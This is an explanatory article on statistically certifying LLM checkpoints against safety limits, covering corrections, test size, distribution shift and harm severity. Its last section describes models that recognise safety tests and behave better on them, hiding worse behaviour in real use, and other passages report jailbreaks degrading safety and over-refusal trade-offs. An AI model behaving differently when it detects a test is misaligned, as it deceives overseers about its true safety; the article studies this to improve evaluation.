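This limit is valid for one checkpoint chosen before testing. If twenty checkpoints all fail 0.30% of the time and each gets its own 1,000 items, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no failures. To check all twenty together, the developer can divide the 5% error level by 20, which raises the limit to 0.60%. MCB didn't need this division because only one checkpoint can be the safest, whereas all twenty can be over a fixed limit.

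| Checkpoints checked together | Upper limit after 1,000 items without a failure | Failure-free items needed to certify a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.44% | 4,380 |
| 20 | 0.60% | 5,989 |

A developer who tests only the chosen checkpoint on a confirmation set needs the 2,995 items in the first row. A developer who also wants a few fallback checkpoints should include them in the test from the start, which requires a larger test.

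Good checkpoints often fail a test that requires a perfect score. A checkpoint that fails 0.05% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 items. It would need a failure rate of about 0.0075% to have an 80% chance. A larger test can allow some failures. With about 19,440 items and up to 12 failures allowed, the checkpoint at half the limit passes about 82% of the time, while one at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

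The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which inverts the binomial test, gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate for any number of failures. One failure in 1,000 items gives an upper limit of 0.47%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the interval's lower limit is often zero when failures are rare. A test without failures therefore puts an upper limit on a checkpoint's failure rate but gives no evidence that the checkpoint ever fails.

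Public safety tests are too small to show that a model's harm rate is below 0.1%. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would have a 12% chance of passing them all.

For much rarer harms, adding prompts soon becomes impractical. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of unsafe answers that occur once in a million attempts, which ordinary testing will almost never reveal. Kaur suggests looking for tests that better separate unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure by the team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts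 without a harmful answer in a test to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from 0.05%. Estimating those percentages is difficult, however, and requires trying the attack on reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable.

### Proposing a standard and testing it

*StepCOPS* is a method for certifying candidates and choosing one. It uses scores from 0 to 100, given by a panel of three judge models, instead of passes and failures. For each candidate, the goal is to certify a *floor*, a score that the candidate falls below on less than 10% of items.

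1. **Fix the rules.** The developer fixes the candidates, the judges and the scoring method before looking at any results.
2. **Propose floors.** Every candidate answers 4,000 items. Its proposed floor is the 7.5th percentile of its scores, which leaves some room for error.
3. **Test the floors on fresh items.** Every candidate answers 2,500 new items, and the developer counts the scores below its floor. If the floor is too high, the expected count is at least 250. An exact binomial test gives the probability of a count as low as the observed one when the true share is 10%.
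4. **Apply Holm's correction.** The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/24, the next with 5%/23, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The threshold can rise because each correct certification leaves fewer candidates that could be certified by mistake.
5. **Choose or abstain.** The developer picks the certified candidate with the highest floor. If no certified floor reaches a minimum set in advance, the developer picks nothing.

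The items must be independent, but the candidates' scores on an item can be correlated in any way. In the paper's worked example, the candidate with the highest certified floor had the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.29%, which met Holm's threshold of 0.33% but not Bonferroni's of 0.21%.

The paper compares StepCOPS with COPS, a simpler method that uses one sample to calculate a lower limit on every candidate's 10th percentile at once. The experiments used 24 configurations and 11 benchmarks covering safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factual accuracy and unnecessary refusals. Over 500 trials, the floor selected by StepCOPS was valid 96.4% of the time and averaged 1.5 points higher than with COPS or Bonferroni's correction. StepCOPS abstained in 2.4% of trials. The candidate with the best average score, 82.4, ranked 18th by its 10th percentile, so choosing by average could have hidden many bad answers.

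But the reported figures don't fit the design. Among 4,000 independent scores, about 400 should fall below the true 10th percentile, with a standard deviation of 19. A proposed floor is too high only if that number is about 300 or lower. This should practically never happen, yet the floor was too high in about 18 of the 500 trials. COPS with 2,500 items would use each candidate's 208th-lowest score, roughly the 8.3rd percentile. That is usually higher than the 7.5th percentile that StepCOPS proposes, so COPS should have had the advantage. Strong dependence between items might explain some of this, but it would also break an assumption of the proof. The proof is sound, but the 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that StepCOPS is better than COPS.

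Holm's correction never certifies fewer candidates than Bonferroni's, though the practical benefit may be small. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) compared the two in 432 cases. Holm's correction enlarged the certified set in 108 of them and changed the chosen policy in 51, but the largest improvement in the share of false alarms suppressed was 0.87 percentage points.

### The same method with a limit on failures

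For a pass-or-fail test, the developer sets the limit directly and can skip the proposed floors. If the limit is $L$ and a checkpoint fails $x$ of $n$ fresh items, the p-value is

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,L)\le x\big).$$

A small p-value means that a checkpoint at the limit would rarely do so well. Suppose four checkpoints answer 2,000 fresh items, and the limit is 1%, or 20 expected failures:

| Checkpoint | Failures | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
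|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 0.20% | 1.25% | Certified |
| G | 10 | 1.05% | 1.67% | Certified |
| H | 11 | 2.09% | 2.50% | Certified |
| J | 17 | 29.6% | 5.00% | Not certified |

Bonferroni's correction would test every checkpoint at the 1.25% level and leave out H. Checkpoint J's observed failure rate of 0.85% is below the limit, but a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 1% would do at least as well almost 30% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that J is acceptable, although it may be.

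### Choosing among acceptable checkpoints

The developer can now release any of F, G or H, such as whichever is best at programming. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain why this choice doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. With 95% probability, every certified candidate meets the limit, so the one the developer picks does too, even if the developer uses the same data to pick it.

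Choosing from MCB's retained set is riskier because some checkpoints in it may be much less safe than the best, as C might have been in the first example. To claim both that a checkpoint meets the standard and that it is close to the safest, the developer can split the 5% error level equally, testing each claim at 2.5%.

Choosing on harm alone can favour a checkpoint that refuses too much. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that the model with the lowest harm rate in a pool of 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Such trade-offs may be common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. The developer therefore needs to test for unnecessary refusals separately, and can either set a fixed limit on them or use the results to choose among the certified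 checkpoints. The developer can weigh running costs at the same stage.

If each of several safety tests has its own limit, a checkpoint should have to pass them all. Farzaneh and Simeone use the checkpoint's largest p-value as its combined p-value, so a checkpoint with p-values of 0.2% for cybersecurity and 3% for self-harm has a combined p-value of 3%. The developer doesn't have to divide the error level among the tests, because an unacceptable checkpoint can be certified only if it passes a test whose limit it truly exceeds. The developer still has to correct for the number of checkpoints.

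Requiring a checkpoint to pass every test can reject good checkpoints. One with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing all three. But leaving a requirement out of the certification can be dangerous. In a wireless scheduling example with limits on two kinds of delay, Farzaneh and Simeone found that controlling only one left the other above its limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which was controlled.

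*Pareto testing* can reduce the extra testing that many candidates require. The developer uses one set of items to drop every checkpoint that another matches or beats on all the measures, and ranks the rest by how likely they are to meet the limits. The developer then tests them in that order on fresh items, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first checkpoint that doesn't pass. Showing that a checkpoint meets a 0.1% limit then takes about 3,000 failure-free items, however many checkpoints there are. But if the first checkpoint doesn't pass, the developer can't certify any of the others.

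Developers have to fix the limits, the order and the treatment of borderline cases before they see the results. The developers of Agaram 2.5B set such a rule in advance but waived one item when no checkpoint was eligible. They disclosed the waiver, so readers can judge it, but a 95% guarantee no longer holds if the rule is changed after the results are seen. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, the target rates and the decision criteria in advance. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

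### Evaluating a shortlist when there is no fixed limit

Sometimes the developer wants to see the results before deciding how much harm to tolerate. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) handles this by estimating the whole distribution of each shortlisted candidate's scores. For a graded harm score, the distribution gives the share of answers at or below each level of severity. The developer can then consider different limits without testing a new hypothesis for each.

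The method uses all the items both to choose the shortlist and to evaluate it. It corrects for the selection by widening the confidence band around each estimated distribution, and widens it more when the shortlist is a smaller share of the candidates. The guarantee covers the *false coverage rate*, the average share of shortlisted candidates whose bands miss the true distribution. This is weaker than controlling family-wise error, because with a shortlist of ten at the 5% level, it would allow one wrong band in every other test.

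Splitting the items between selection and evaluation is often better for choosing a single checkpoint. By the paper's formula, for one winner out of twenty at the 5% level, reusing all the items gives a narrower band than splitting only if the split reserves less than about 37% of them for evaluation. With 1,000 items, reusing them all gives a band of plus or minus 7 percentage points, while reserving half gives about plus or minus 6. Both are far too wide for failure rates near 2%. The paper also gives a variable-width version that may suit rare failures better, but an exact binomial limit on a confirmation set is simpler when the outcome is only pass or fail. The paper's method handles only one measure at a time.

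### Test items that are unlike real use

All these guarantees apply to the population the test items were drawn from. If the released model receives different kinds of requests, even a perfect score puts no limit on its failure rate in use, unless the developer can justify a link between test performance and performance in use.

Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the queries. The difference is partly intentional, because the test prompts imitate attacks and the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. In a list of safeguards for the MLCommons benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025) reports that the consortium had not compared its test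 prompts with prompts from a system in use.

Bhatti and Vaddina took results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests, picked the model with the lowest harm rate on some of the requests, and checked it on the others. When they divided the requests at random, the chosen model's harm rate was about 3 percentage points above that of the best model on the remaining requests. When they held out whole categories of harm, the gap was about 11 points. A larger sample of the same categories would reduce the first gap, but it couldn't show which model does best on categories the developer never tested.

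The system around the model in the test also has to match the one in deployment. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores, but only because filters in the companies' interfaces blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores are relevant to a product with the same filters, but they can't help a developer choose between two checkpoints behind those filters. Attacks can also change the results. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate under normal use, but that safety fell for every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks.

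### Harms that count equally

A pass-or-fail test counts an insult and a set of usable weapon instructions as one failure each. Suppose checkpoint A gives 20 rude answers, and checkpoint B gives nine rude answers and three sets of weapon instructions. B has 12 failures to A's 20, but few people would call it safer. Testing more items would only make the estimate of this misleading total more precise.

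Most tests have this problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

How often people make each kind of request matters too. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are among real user queries. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones, about twice the rate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates don't account for severity, and one self-harm failure may be worse than many hateful answers.

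A developer can assign a weight to each kind of failure and compare weighted averages. The paired standard errors work for these scores, but a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the result, so the test may need many more items. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm is usually easier to defend, because the developer doesn't have to decide how much worse weapon instructions are than insults.

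### Models that recognise a test

Selection can favour the checkpoint that is best at recognising tests. Suppose checkpoint A fails 4% of the time in real use, but recognises three-quarters of the test items as tests and never fails those. Its measured failure rate will be 1%. Checkpoint B fails 2% of the time both in real use and on the test. A large enough MCB test will almost certainly discard B, even though B is safer. Fresh items won't help if they are just as recognisable.

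Models carry the information needed to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier, given one prompt of each kind, could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time. This doesn't mean that the models act on the distinction.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language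 Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Counting how often each checkpoint mentions a test is an easy but rough check. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of a formatting test from suspicion of a safety test, and warns that the overall rate can change without a similar change in the safety-related part. A checkpoint may also recognise a test without mentioning it. If the checkpoints differ clearly in how often they mention safety tests, the developer should compare them again on items that look more like ordinary use before trusting the ranking.
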